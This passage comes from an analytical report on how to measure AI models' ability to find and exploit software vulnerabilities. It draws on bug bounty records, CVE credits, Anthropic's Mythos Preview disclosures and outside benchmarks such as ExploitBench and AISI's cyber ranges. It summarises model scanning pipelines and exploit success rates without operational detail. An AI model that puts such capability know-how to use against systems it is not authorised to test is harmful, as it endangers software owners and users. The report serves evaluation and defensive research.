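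Duplicate reports also complicate the valid rate. Stenberg now receives detailed duplicates so similar that people could not have written them independently. If ten people run the same model on the same code and it finds the same real flaw each time, the programme records one vulnerability and nine duplicates. If duplicates are not counted as valid, the valid rate would be 10%, even though the model was right every time.

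### Undeclared AI use

One way to compare reports made with and without AI is to ask reporters whether they used it. Stenberg required reporters to declare AI use on a form, but people admitted it in only three or four reports and then stopped. curl also tried banning people who used AI, so reporters had good reason to hide it.

Staff can instead guess whether a hunter used AI, and Stenberg finds AI reports easy to recognise by their language, length and detail. But these features only indicate whether AI wrote the report. Staff could wrongly credit AI with a flaw that a hunter found by hand and asked a chatbot to write up, or miss its role when a hunter found the flaw with a model but wrote the report without one.

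Researchers can no longer compare curl reports made with AI to those made without it. Stenberg says that every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent. Comparing models with each other would still be useful, but reporters rarely say which model they used.

A bounty programme can get more accurate answers about AI use if disclosing it doesn't affect payment. Wordfence, a security company that runs a bounty programme for the website software WordPress, pays researchers the same whether or not they used AI. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports with declared AI use rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring. The total number of reports grew by 453% from October.

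These figures suggest that AI was not the only cause of the growth, or that some researchers still hid their use of it. For every 100 reports the programme received in an average period before the rise, it later received 553. The share with declared AI use rose from 16% to 66%, so those reports grew from 16 to about 365, while the rest more than doubled, from 84 to about 188. Wordfence does not say what share of each group's reports were valid, which would have been more useful.

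### XBOW's climb up the HackerOne ranking

In June 2025, XBOW announced that its system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. Two months later, the system ranked first in the world for the second quarter. Its method was publicly known, unlike that of some other bounty hunters.

The leaderboard ranks hunters by reputation points. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a hunter gains 7 points for an accepted report and none for an informative one, and loses 5 for a "not applicable" one and 10 for spam. HackerOne takes the 7 points back if the programme later closes an accepted report without resolving it. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average payment. The system rewards volume, since a hunter with four accepted reports and four small bounties gets 68 points, while one with a single report that earns a top bounty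 gets 57.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 submissions.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

By XBOW's own counts, programmes had ruled on 886 of its reports and accepted 433, or 49%. If the duplicates were also real flaws, the share rises to 72%, which still contradicts XBOW's statement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Both figures are well above HackerOne's usual 25%, partly because XBOW's security team reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The team also withdrew most of the 36 reports in the "not applicable" row.

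People also helped to choose the targets. HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands, and XBOW built a scoring system to pick the most promising, though interpreting each programme's rules took some manual work. One programme expelled XBOW because the programme did not allow automatic scanners. Once pointed at a target, the system worked alone, although CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports that engineers adjusted the model when a task took more than 100 attempts.

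The severity of the flaws is disputed. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW did well on volume but not yet on business impact, and put its score at around 17, apparently on an impact scale of 1 to 50. XBOW counters that programme owners rated 296 of its findings from the previous 90 days as high or critical. That is a third of the 885 findings it lists, about the same share as for all valid findings on HackerOne. But programmes had accepted only 433 of XBOW's reports in total, so more than half of the 885 ratings were for reports that programmes had rejected or not yet judged.

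Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, observed that systems like XBOW's find flaws that a program can easily test for and confirm. For example, XBOW confirms a cross-site scripting flaw by opening the page in an automated browser and checking that the planted script runs, but there is no such test for a refund process that customers can abuse.

If a laboratory had concluded in mid-2025 that AI could not find unknown flaws in live company websites, any one of the 130 resolved reports would have been enough to disprove that conclusion. Human review hardly weakens this evidence, because the reviewers checked flaws that the system had already found.

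First place is much weaker evidence that AI had matched the best human hunters. The ranking compared individuals with a company that had investors and a large computing budget, and HackerOne later separated the two on its leaderboards. Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, told CyberScoop that the system cost more to run than it earned. The ranking does not account for that cost or for how many targets XBOW attacked without success.

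### What prices do to the record

Higher rewards attract bug hunters, so a change in rewards can look like a change in ability. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied this at Google, which raised the top reward in one of its programmes from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. They chose the period partly because AI tools had not yet affected the results, and compared the programme with two others at Google whose rewards stayed the same.

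In the six months after the reward increase, the number of bugs that reviewers singled out for exceptional reports rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The two comparison programmes had no significant increase. The total number of bugs rose by 37%, but the evidence that higher rewards caused that rise was weak. New researchers joined at the same rate as before, though a small group of them were very productive. An analyst who knew nothing about the rewards would have seen the number of exceptional reports triple within months, and could easily have attributed the rise to a new AI model.

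The response to higher pay also depended heavily on the kind of bug. Average pay for bugs of high or critical severity rose by 230% and their number by 55%. For the exceptional reports, pay rose by 157% and the number by 211%. An analyst therefore can't remove the effect of money by dividing a count by the change in rewards.

AI seems to be changing prices as well. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said that payouts rose by 26% in the first half of 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). If valid findings grew by 76% over the same period, as they did in March, the average payment per valid finding fell by about 28%. Delayed payments, or a shift towards programmes that don't pay, may explain some of the gap. Sprague also said that companies have less reason to pay for routine flaws that automated tools can find. If so, a model's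 bounty income would understate its progress, because the price of a flaw drops once models can find it easily.

The rising severity of reports is also ambiguous. According to Rice, the share of valid findings rated high or critical on HackerOne rose to 32%, after long staying between 26 and 28%. Together with the growth in volume, that implies about 3,800 such findings in March 2026, compared with about 1,800 a year earlier. Rice concludes that researchers with AI are going deeper. But 68% of respondents in HackerOne's survey said that AI had pushed them towards complex bugs with higher bounties, so part of the change may come from which bugs people choose to look for.

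Market growth also increases the number of bug reports. Positive Technologies' *Year in review at Standoff Bug Bounty* reports that in 2025 the number of programmes on its platform more than doubled and the number of registered hunters rose by 74%, to 32,000. With that many more targets and hunters, reports could have multiplied without AI. By June 2026, HackerOne was reporting that submissions had risen 92% in a year, but that figure does not show how much of the rise came from more hunters and how much from more reports per hunter.

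### Bounties as a laboratory test

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real flaws with real bounty prices, but outside the bounty market. It uses 40 past bounties from 25 real software systems, with awards from $10 to $30,485. In separate tasks, an agent has to find a flaw without a description, exploit a described flaw, or repair one. The best success rates in 2025 were 12.5% for finding, 67.5% for exploiting and 90% for repairing. Those models are now obsolete, but the gap shows how much of a bounty hunter's work is finding the flaw.

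*BountyBench* gives every agent the same 40 bounties and records failures, so testers can calculate success rates, which platform records don't allow, and compare two models under the same conditions. However, the agent does not choose its targets, compete with other hunters or persuade a sceptical maintainer. The dollar value of the flaws it finds also differs from what it could earn, since most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. One flaw at the top of the price range is worth as much as 3,000 at the bottom, so a total in dollars can depend on a single success. Later models may also have read the published reports in training.

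To calibrate *BountyBench* against the market, a laboratory would need to know what hunters found per dollar with each of several models. Platforms currently publish no data from which it could work this out.

### Data that would make the records usable

A platform could fix several of these problems with data it already holds. For each report, it could publish the date, the final state, the severity the programme assigned, the payment, and anonymous codes for the hunter and the programme. The hunter codes matter most because they would let an analyst follow the same 500 experienced hunters before and after a model's release and exclude the newcomers who distort the overall valid rate. The platform should give accounts with the same owner a single code and list the dates on which programmes changed their rewards or rules.

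It would also help to know which duplicate reports describe the same flaw. Suppose hunters using model A report 80 flaws in a group of programmes, hunters using model B report 100 in the same programmes, and 20 flaws appear in both sets. Model B's users found 20 of the 80 flaws that model A's users reported, or 25%. This gives a rough measure of what B's users missed, which ordinary bounty records never contain. The 25% probably overstates the share of all flaws that B's users found, because both groups tend to find the easy ones. The method also works only if both groups had time to search before the programmes fixed anything.

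To make that comparison, a platform has to know which model each hunter used. Wordfence's equal pay removes one reason for hunters to lie about this, and a platform could remove another by hiding their answers from the staff who judge their reports.

Data on failed hunts and costs is the hardest to get, because only the hunter has it. A platform could pay a few hundred volunteers a small fee to log every target they try, the hours they work, the model and settings they use, and what they spend on the model, whether or not they find anything. The volunteers would not be typical hunters, but their logs would let an analyst count the attempts made with each model, calculate its success rate, and compare that with the rate in laboratory tests.

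## Vulnerability records that credit AI

Bug bounty platforms keep most reports private, but a flaw in software that other people run usually gets a public CVE record. Anyone can download the full list, and some records name the person, company or AI system that found the flaw. Counting the records that name AI may be an easy way to learn what models achieve outside the laboratory.

### How a record comes to name a finder

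The CNA that issues a CVE number also writes the record. As Syed (2026) explains in *Never Emitted*, the record format has a section for credits. Each entry has a role, such as finder, reporter, analyst or coordinator, and a free-text field where the CNA can write any name. A CNA must describe the flaw, list the affected products and give references, but the credits are optional.

The format also has no standard label for AI. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) describes a study in which Google's researchers point this out. If a researcher uses Claude to find a flaw, the credit might name the researcher, their employer, the employer's AI product, or Claude. An analyst who searches the records for "Claude" will find only the ones that name Claude.

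CVE records can also omit credits that appear in a project's security advisory. GitHub issues CVEs for many of the projects it hosts. A project's advisory can credit the people who reported a flaw, and GitHub displays their names once they accept. Syed examined 238 CVE records that GitHub had issued for flaws whose advisories publicly credited someone, and none of the records contained a credit. All of them included a severity score and the type of weakness, which are also optional, so GitHub was not leaving out credits because it filled in only the required fields.

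The omission may just be unfinished work. In January 2023 a user asked GitHub to add credits to the advisory files it offers for download. A GitHub employee replied that including them would have made a recent project two to three times as much work, and that the company had postponed adding them. The reply was only about those files, but in August 2026 Syed found credits missing from the CVE records as well.

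Other issuers handle credits very differently. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a small software foundation, used a free tool to include credits in all 18 of its records in Syed's sample. Syed also checked 4,889 records from the summer of 2026, whether or not the flaw had a known finder. The table shows some of the issuers, including WPScan, which covers add-ons for WordPress, and VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software.

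| Issuer | Records | Share with credits |
|---|---|---|
| WPScan | 342 | 100% |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 92% |
| Apache | 96 | 62% |
| Red Hat | 143 | 57% |
| GitHub | 570 | 0% |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0% |
| Linux | 416 | 0% |
| All issuers | 4,889 | 47% |

Many analysts will never see a credit even when the issuer includes one. Most security tools take their data from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which copies CVE records but has no field for credits. Syed looked up 43 credited records there, and the credits were missing from all of them. An analyst who used only that database could wrongly conclude that AI had found no vulnerabilities.

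### What missing credits do to a count

A record may lack credits because the vendor found the flaw itself, the finder asked to stay anonymous, or nobody copied the finder's name into the record. The name was not copied in any of GitHub's 238 records, but for most other issuers there is no way to tell which reason applies.

The gaps are spread unevenly. GitHub, Microsoft and Linux together issued 29% of the records in Syed's census and credited nobody, so an analyst can't allow for the missing half by roughly doubling the count. The lack of credits in GitHub's records is especially serious because anyone can give open-source code to a model. Garrity (2026) reports in *The First CVE Wave* that GitHub issued nearly six times as many CVEs in the first months of 2026 as a year earlier. According to GitHub, no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume. Garrity thinks this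 is most likely because many people now have access to models that are good at finding flaws. If so, a count of credits misses one of the places where AI has had the largest effect.

Uneven gaps in crediting can also distort a trend. Suppose one issuer credits every finder and another credits nobody. In the first year, each issuer records 100 flaws found by AI. In the second year, the first issuer records 100 and the other records 900. The true number has risen from 200 to 1,000, but the credited number is still 100. If the other issuer starts crediting finders in the third year, the credited number will rise tenfold even if AI finds no more flaws than in the second. An analyst could mistake that change of policy for a large increase in ability.

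Analysts can fill some of the gaps with the lists of finds that AI developers and security companies publish. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review of AI's record in vulnerability research, counts a flaw as AI-found if its credits or such a list names an AI system or the company that runs it. This method favours companies with something to sell, because a researcher who uses a chatbot without saying so won't appear on any list. The AI-credited records in the review come from only a few dozen organisations each quarter.

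A credit that gives only the researcher's name doesn't show whether AI was used. Wordfence included credits in all 121 of its records in Syed's census, and by the spring about two thirds of the reports it received declared AI use. Some flaws found with AI never get a record, because cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE.

Lbath and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound. It is a lower bound on flaws that AI helped to find, but not on flaws that AI found without human help. The researcher Naveen Sunkavally used Claude to find a serious flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs, and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Other finders may have done much more of the work themselves and still credited an AI product. Sunkavally also told Garrity's readers that Claude often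 turns up interesting problems too minor to be worth reporting, which CVE records can't show.

### What the monthly total measures

Since credits are patchy, an analyst might prefer to count all CVEs and look for a rise when better models appear. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 3,009 new records for November 2025 and 17,223 for November 2026, a 5.7-fold increase. This comparison exaggerates the rise, because November 2025 had the lowest monthly total of that year, while December had 5,432. Compared with the 2025 monthly average of about 3,980, the increase is 4.3-fold, still far above the 20% growth in the yearly total from 2024 to 2025.

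Epoch AI dates each record by when it was published, so changes in publishing delays affect the total. Participants in a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described backlogs and publishing delays. A backlog lowers the total while it builds up and raises it while it is being cleared. Suppose people report 5,000 valid flaws every month, but for six months issuers can process only 4,000 a month. They then hire more staff and clear the 6,000 waiting reports over two months while keeping up with new ones. The published total doubles from 4,000 to 8,000 a month, although people found flaws at the same rate throughout.

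Changes in issuing rules can have a similar effect. The Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024 and began giving CVEs to thousands of bug fixes it had carried over to older versions. The monthly total for all issuers rose from 2,582 in January to 4,991 in May, long before AI was finding flaws in large numbers.

The number of issuers has also grown, to 543 by Syed's count in August 2026. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told the forum that more issuers means more records for flaws that would once have gone undocumented. Individual issuers can also produce more records. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the company expanded its issuing of CVEs in the first half of the year to help defenders learn about flaws. Lbath and colleagues list six issuers that produced two thirds of the year's increase: VulnCheck, GitHub, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome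 and Microsoft.

These changes cannot explain the whole rise. Lbath and colleagues compared the first ten months of 2025 with the same months of 2026 and found growth in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest issuers. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after growing by at most 1.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. Newly approved issuers cannot explain such a sharp change at established vendors. Lbath and colleagues suggest that the owners of code have gained most from AI, which fits the rise in CVEs at companies with early access to Mythos Preview.

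Even if AI caused the entire increase, the total would not measure how capable the models are, because the number of people searching has grown too. In the first ten months of 2026, CVE records credited 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. Finders increased by a factor of 2.6 and credited records by a factor of 2.1, so the average finder was credited on fewer records. Newcomers' share of the credits rose to 70%, from 51% in 2025, after falling for several years.

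The newcomers are the most interesting part of these data for a laboratory, because many capability thresholds concern help for people with little expertise. But a newcomer isn't necessarily a beginner, and many may be experienced programmers who had never looked for security flaws, or companies launching AI products. Free-text names also add some error, since a finder whose name is spelled a new way counts as a newcomer. That error affected the 2025 figures too, so it probably doesn't explain the sudden reversal.

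### Why Google's total differs from Epoch AI's

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find flaws and which kinds. Mascellino (2026) gives the group's monthly totals in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, and they do not match Epoch AI's.

| 2026 | Google | Epoch AI |
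|---|---|---|
| January | 5,045 | 4,275 |
| July | 10,477 | 9,756 |
| August | 10,740 | 12,252 |
| Growth, January to August | 2.1-fold | 2.9-fold |

Epoch AI probably counted correctly. Lbath and colleagues used the same public list of CVE records and got a total for the first ten months of 2026 that is within about 1% of Epoch AI's.

The two organisations may be dating flaws differently. If Google assigns each flaw to the month when details first became public, even if the CVE record came later, some flaws that Epoch AI counts in February would belong to January. Google's figure for August would be too low, because some flaws disclosed that month would still have lacked a record when Google collected its data. This would produce the pattern in the table, with Google higher in January and July but lower in August. Differences in how each handles withdrawn records could also contribute.

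Over the same eight months, disclosures either doubled or nearly tripled, depending on the series used. That choice therefore affects any comparison between the growth in CVEs and the growth in a benchmark score.

### The lists of AI-found flaws

Garrity of VulnCheck began a list of CVEs credited to Anthropic after the company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative soon launched a broader list of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck combined the two lists and counted 1,061 vulnerabilities by mid-2026. Attackers were known to have used 14 of them.

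Lbath and colleagues found 268 AI-credited records for 2025 and 2,290 for the first ten months of 2026. In every quarter of 2026, these made up between 2.4 and 2.8% of all records. Applying those percentages to Epoch AI's total for the first half of 2026 and adding the 268 from 2025 gives roughly 1,100 to 1,250, which is close to VulnCheck's 1,061. The agreement suggests both teams counted carefully, but it can't show how many AI finds they missed, because both relied on public credits and announcements.

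The review estimates that AI-credited records grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026 (95% interval 5.3 to 14.8), doubling about every four months (three to five across the interval). The interval allows for random variation around the trend but not for changes in people's willingness to credit AI. The number of AI finds that became public grew only 4.4-fold a year if finders became twice as likely to credit AI over that year, and 17.6-fold if they became half as likely.

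The steady share of records that credit AI, 2.4 to 2.8%, is harder to explain than the growth. The total number of records nearly quadrupled between January and October 2026. Suppose AI found 20 of every 100 flaws in January and was responsible for all of the growth after that. By October there would be 400 flaws for every 100 in January, and AI would have found 320 of them, or 80%. If finders had credited AI equally often throughout, the credited share would have quadrupled too, instead of staying nearly constant.

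So either AI was not behind most of the growth in 2026, or a shrinking share of the flaws it found were credited to it. The second explanation is quite plausible, because much of the growth came from issuers such as GitHub and Microsoft, whose records in Syed's census contained no credits. People may also stop mentioning AI once everyone uses it, and everyone who reports flaws to curl now seems to use it.

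The same problem arises when AI credits are used to explain the increase in records. The first ten months of 2026 had about 50,000 more records than the same months of 2025, and AI-credited records account for only about 4% of the difference. Someone who took the credits at face value would conclude that AI had little to do with the increase.

The age of the flaws provides some evidence that doesn't depend on credits. In software where Lbath and colleagues could date the vulnerable code, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Experts and automated tools had missed these flaws for a decade, so a new search method is a natural explanation for the increase. But most of the increase followed the overall rise in records, and old flaws' share of the dated records grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the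 Linux kernel, the age is known for just 2 to 3% of records.

### Are the flaws that AI finds more serious?

According to Markovic, half of the vulnerabilities that Google identified as likely AI finds allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run their own instructions on someone else's machine. Among other vulnerabilities, the figure was 26%. Google rated 58% of the likely AI finds as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium risk, so the likely AI finds were less often low risk but no more often in the most dangerous categories.

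Google's researchers attribute much of the difference to the targets people choose for their AI agents. Security teams tend to use them on important infrastructure and on the boundaries that keep untrusted users out, where a flaw is more likely to be serious.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 60% of flaws in server software allow remote code execution, compared with 15% of flaws in website add-ons. AI and people are equally good at finding every kind of flaw, but AI agents make 80% of their finds in server software and the rest in add-ons, while people make only 25% of theirs in server software. The share of AI finds that allow remote code execution is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 15% = 51%, and the share of human finds is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 15% = 26%. The choice of targets alone produces this gap, which is almost exactly the same as Google's.

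Lbath and colleagues removed part of this effect by comparing AI-credited records with other records from the same issuers. Throughout 2026, about the same share of each group was rated high or critical. This is compatible with Google's result, because Google used its own risk ratings and compared flaws across all issuers, but it supports Google's caution. Selective publicity may also widen the gap Google found, since a company that wants to show off its AI system has more reason to announce a flaw that gives an attacker control of a server than one that leaks a file name.

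Testing whether AI finds more severe flaws than people do would require a laboratory to give both the same programs and the same amount of time. The penetration testing trial described earlier came closer to this comparison than any set of CVE records can.

### Anthropic's 23,019 findings

Anthropic's disclosures show how much can happen between a finding and a CVE. In May 2026 the company launched a public ledger of its disclosures and reported that Claude had made 23,019 findings. VulnCheck tracked them until July, and Lbath and colleagues give later figures from a dashboard Anthropic updated on 2 November.

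| Date | Stage | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Findings that Anthropic reported | 23,019 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview findings that outside firms had assessed | 1,752 |
| May 2026 | Findings that those firms confirmed | About 1,587 |
| May 2026 | Entries in the public ledger | 1,611 |
| July 2026 | Published CVEs | 126 |
| November 2026 | Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| November 2026 | Reports that led to a fix | 629 |

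By July, there was one CVE for every 183 findings. VulnCheck concluded that AI vulnerability discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", though it thought the effect was real. It also complained that Anthropic had added nothing to the ledger since the launch, even though more than 150 findings had passed the company's own disclosure deadline.

Inflated claims alone can't explain a ratio like that. The outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the findings they assessed. Even if all the remaining findings were false or trivial, about 1,590 confirmed flaws would be left, compared with only 126 CVEs. Most of that smaller gap must come from what happens after someone confirms a flaw.

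Normal delays in fixing flaws account for much of it. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys information about flaws and passes it to vendors, publishes the dates of its reports and the fixes. In a sample of its cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. At that pace, a typical flaw reported in mid-May would be fixed in late August or early September, well after VulnCheck's count. It is fair to criticise Anthropic for the overdue disclosures, but they are better evidence about its record-keeping than about Claude's ability.

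The November figures also point to slow patching. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports that an outside firm reviewed before Anthropic sent them. The rate was similar for syzbot, a comparable pre-AI system that automatically finds bugs in the Linux kernel. Between 2019 and 2023, maintainers fixed 26% of its reports within 90 days. Low fix rates are normal when a machine sends maintainers many reports, even if the reports are accurate.

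Of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, only 5% had led to a fix. These reports may have been less accurate, less severe or newer than those sent by other routes. Lbath and colleagues warn that programmes differ in all these ways, so the route alone can't explain the difference. Figures for rejected reports would help show whether maintainers had rejected most of the unfixed reports, which would mean the count of 3,216 was inflated, or just hadn't read them yet.

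A stronger argument is that 23,019 overstates the number of vulnerabilities, because many real defects are not security flaws. curl accepted only five of OSS-Scanner's 45 reports as vulnerabilities. Other projects have had better results. Lbath and colleagues cite a 97% confirmation rate at wolfSSL, an encryption library. The findings that outside firms assessed may also have been better than average.

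But even at curl's strict rate, the 23,019 findings would yield about 2,560 vulnerabilities, 20 times the July count of 126 CVEs. Slow checking and patching therefore explain most of the shortfall in CVEs, and a laboratory should not treat the 126 as a measure of what Claude can find. It should not use the 23,019 as that measure either, because outsiders had checked only a small part of those findings.

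### A PHP flaw with three finders

Even a complete and honest record can leave it unclear which model to credit. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, in a case that became known as PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) reports that the researchers behind the PHP2Shell website describe their work as AI-assisted. But Lbath and colleagues report that three parties told PHP's developers about the same flaw within six weeks.

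Such coincidences used to be rare. By one estimate that the review cites, other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year. Three reports in six weeks suggest that the flaw had become much easier to find, though the finders may not have been independent. One might have heard a rumour, or noticed the exploitation attempts that Amazon's security team saw before the flaw became public. The maintainers of the Linux kernel already expect such overlap, and ask people to treat any bug they find with AI as public knowledge.

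If the three parties used different models, the case would be evidence that several models can find the flaw, rather than just one. A laboratory would want to know whether they did, particularly if it had concluded that only a restricted model could find such a flaw. A CVE record that named all three parties would not show which models they used.

Credit can be hard to divide even among the models one team uses. A team might use one model to search the code, another to check the suspected flaw and a third to write the exploit, much as XBOW assigns different models to different jobs. If the first model flagged 500 suspicious places and the second picked out the one with the real flaw, neither found it alone. The team could test each model's contribution by repeating the search without it, but few teams have a reason to do that once they have their CVE.

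The uplift from any single model also looks smaller when others find the same flaw. If the first party to report the PHP flaw had never used AI, the developers would still have heard about it within six weeks. That party's model therefore gave them at most six weeks' extra notice, though this doesn't make the model any less able to find the flaw. Giving each finder's model full credit would count this one flaw as three successes.

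## Claude Mythos Preview: test scores and field results compared

Claude Mythos Preview allows the best comparison so far between test scores and field results, because Anthropic made specific claims about the model, outsiders tested it, and large software companies then used it for months on their own products.

### What Anthropic claimed in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. The company's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that AI models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It also says that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it found nearly all of them without human steering.

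*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search software for flaws. The model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, read the code, ran the program to test their suspicions and wrote a report. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but the total for all thousand runs is a fairer measure of the flaw's cost because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

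Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview is much better at developing exploits than Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never built a working one on its own. Given known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. From a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of them. The researchers add that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

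They also report failures. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had written exploits that worked for users with an account on the machine, but none that worked remotely. It found a flaw in the software that separates customers' virtual machines in the cloud, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Anthropic therefore published cryptographic hashes of some of the reports and exploits it withheld. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file even slightly produces a different code. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the report existed in April. The hash does not show whether the flaw is real or how many other attempts failed.

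Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. They shared up to $100 million in usage credits and could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source projects. Many partners had received the model several weeks before 7 April, so it could have begun to affect vulnerability records in March.

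### Outside tests

AISI first tested an early checkpoint, a version saved earlier in the model's development. AISI reported that this checkpoint solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. It finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. The failure is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

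In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able models would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time.

Two new academic benchmarks showed a clearer gap between Mythos Preview and other models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Only one other model achieved it at all, on two flaws and with the help of a proprietary scaffold. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the assigned flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Opus 4.6. When flags captured by any route are counted, its lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks to 226 against 210, which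 could easily be chance. Standard defences were on in ExploitBench and off in the main ExploitGym run, so Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 may be mainly in getting past defences, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

Anthropic's staff ran the Mythos Preview trials on both benchmarks, although ExploitBench's makers checked the results and transcripts. Mosk cites ExploitBench scores from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which also rated Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5, by 57.2 to 40.7.

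### One index from about fifteen benchmarks

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. Averaging the scores would not work, because few models have taken every test and 50% on one benchmark may be harder to reach than 90% on another. Epoch AI instead used a modified version of the method behind its general Capabilities Index. That method estimates an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark at the same time, and expects a model to score

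1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a model has not taken a benchmark, its results on the others still give an estimate of its ability.

Epoch AI also adjusted for the ExploitGym flaws that probably can't be fully exploited, which raises Mythos Preview's score from 17% to 27%. It then compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so at the earlier pace, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

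Much of the jump comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. Anthropic helped develop SCONE-bench, in which models steal simulated funds from cryptocurrency programs. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on all of these tests except AISI's ranges, so the estimate depends heavily on trials by the model's developer.

Most of the fifteen benchmarks test exploit building, so the seven-month lead provides very little evidence about discovery. IAPS's policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* concludes from Anthropic's reports that the model's biggest advance was in finding unknown flaws, but the benchmark results don't support that ranking.

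### Why GPT-5.5 looked just as good

The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was stronger than the early checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as GPT-5.5. In the spring, some commentators argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview and that Anthropic's warnings were therefore exaggerated, but some of their comparisons used the early checkpoint.

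Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, and the formula above shows why that hides differences between models. With *s* = 1, a model 3 units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95% and a model 5 units above it scores 99%, a difference of only four points. On a harder benchmark, the same two models could score 27% and 73%. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, and the harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared only after its launch.

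### The surge at 21 organisations

To study vulnerability discovery, Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published for 21 large vendors and open-source projects. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

High and critical CVEs grew more slowly across all issuers, including the 21. In Epoch AI's data, they were 57% above the 2025 monthly average in April and 99% above it in May. They were already 79% above it in March, when some partners had early access and everyone could use Opus 4.6.

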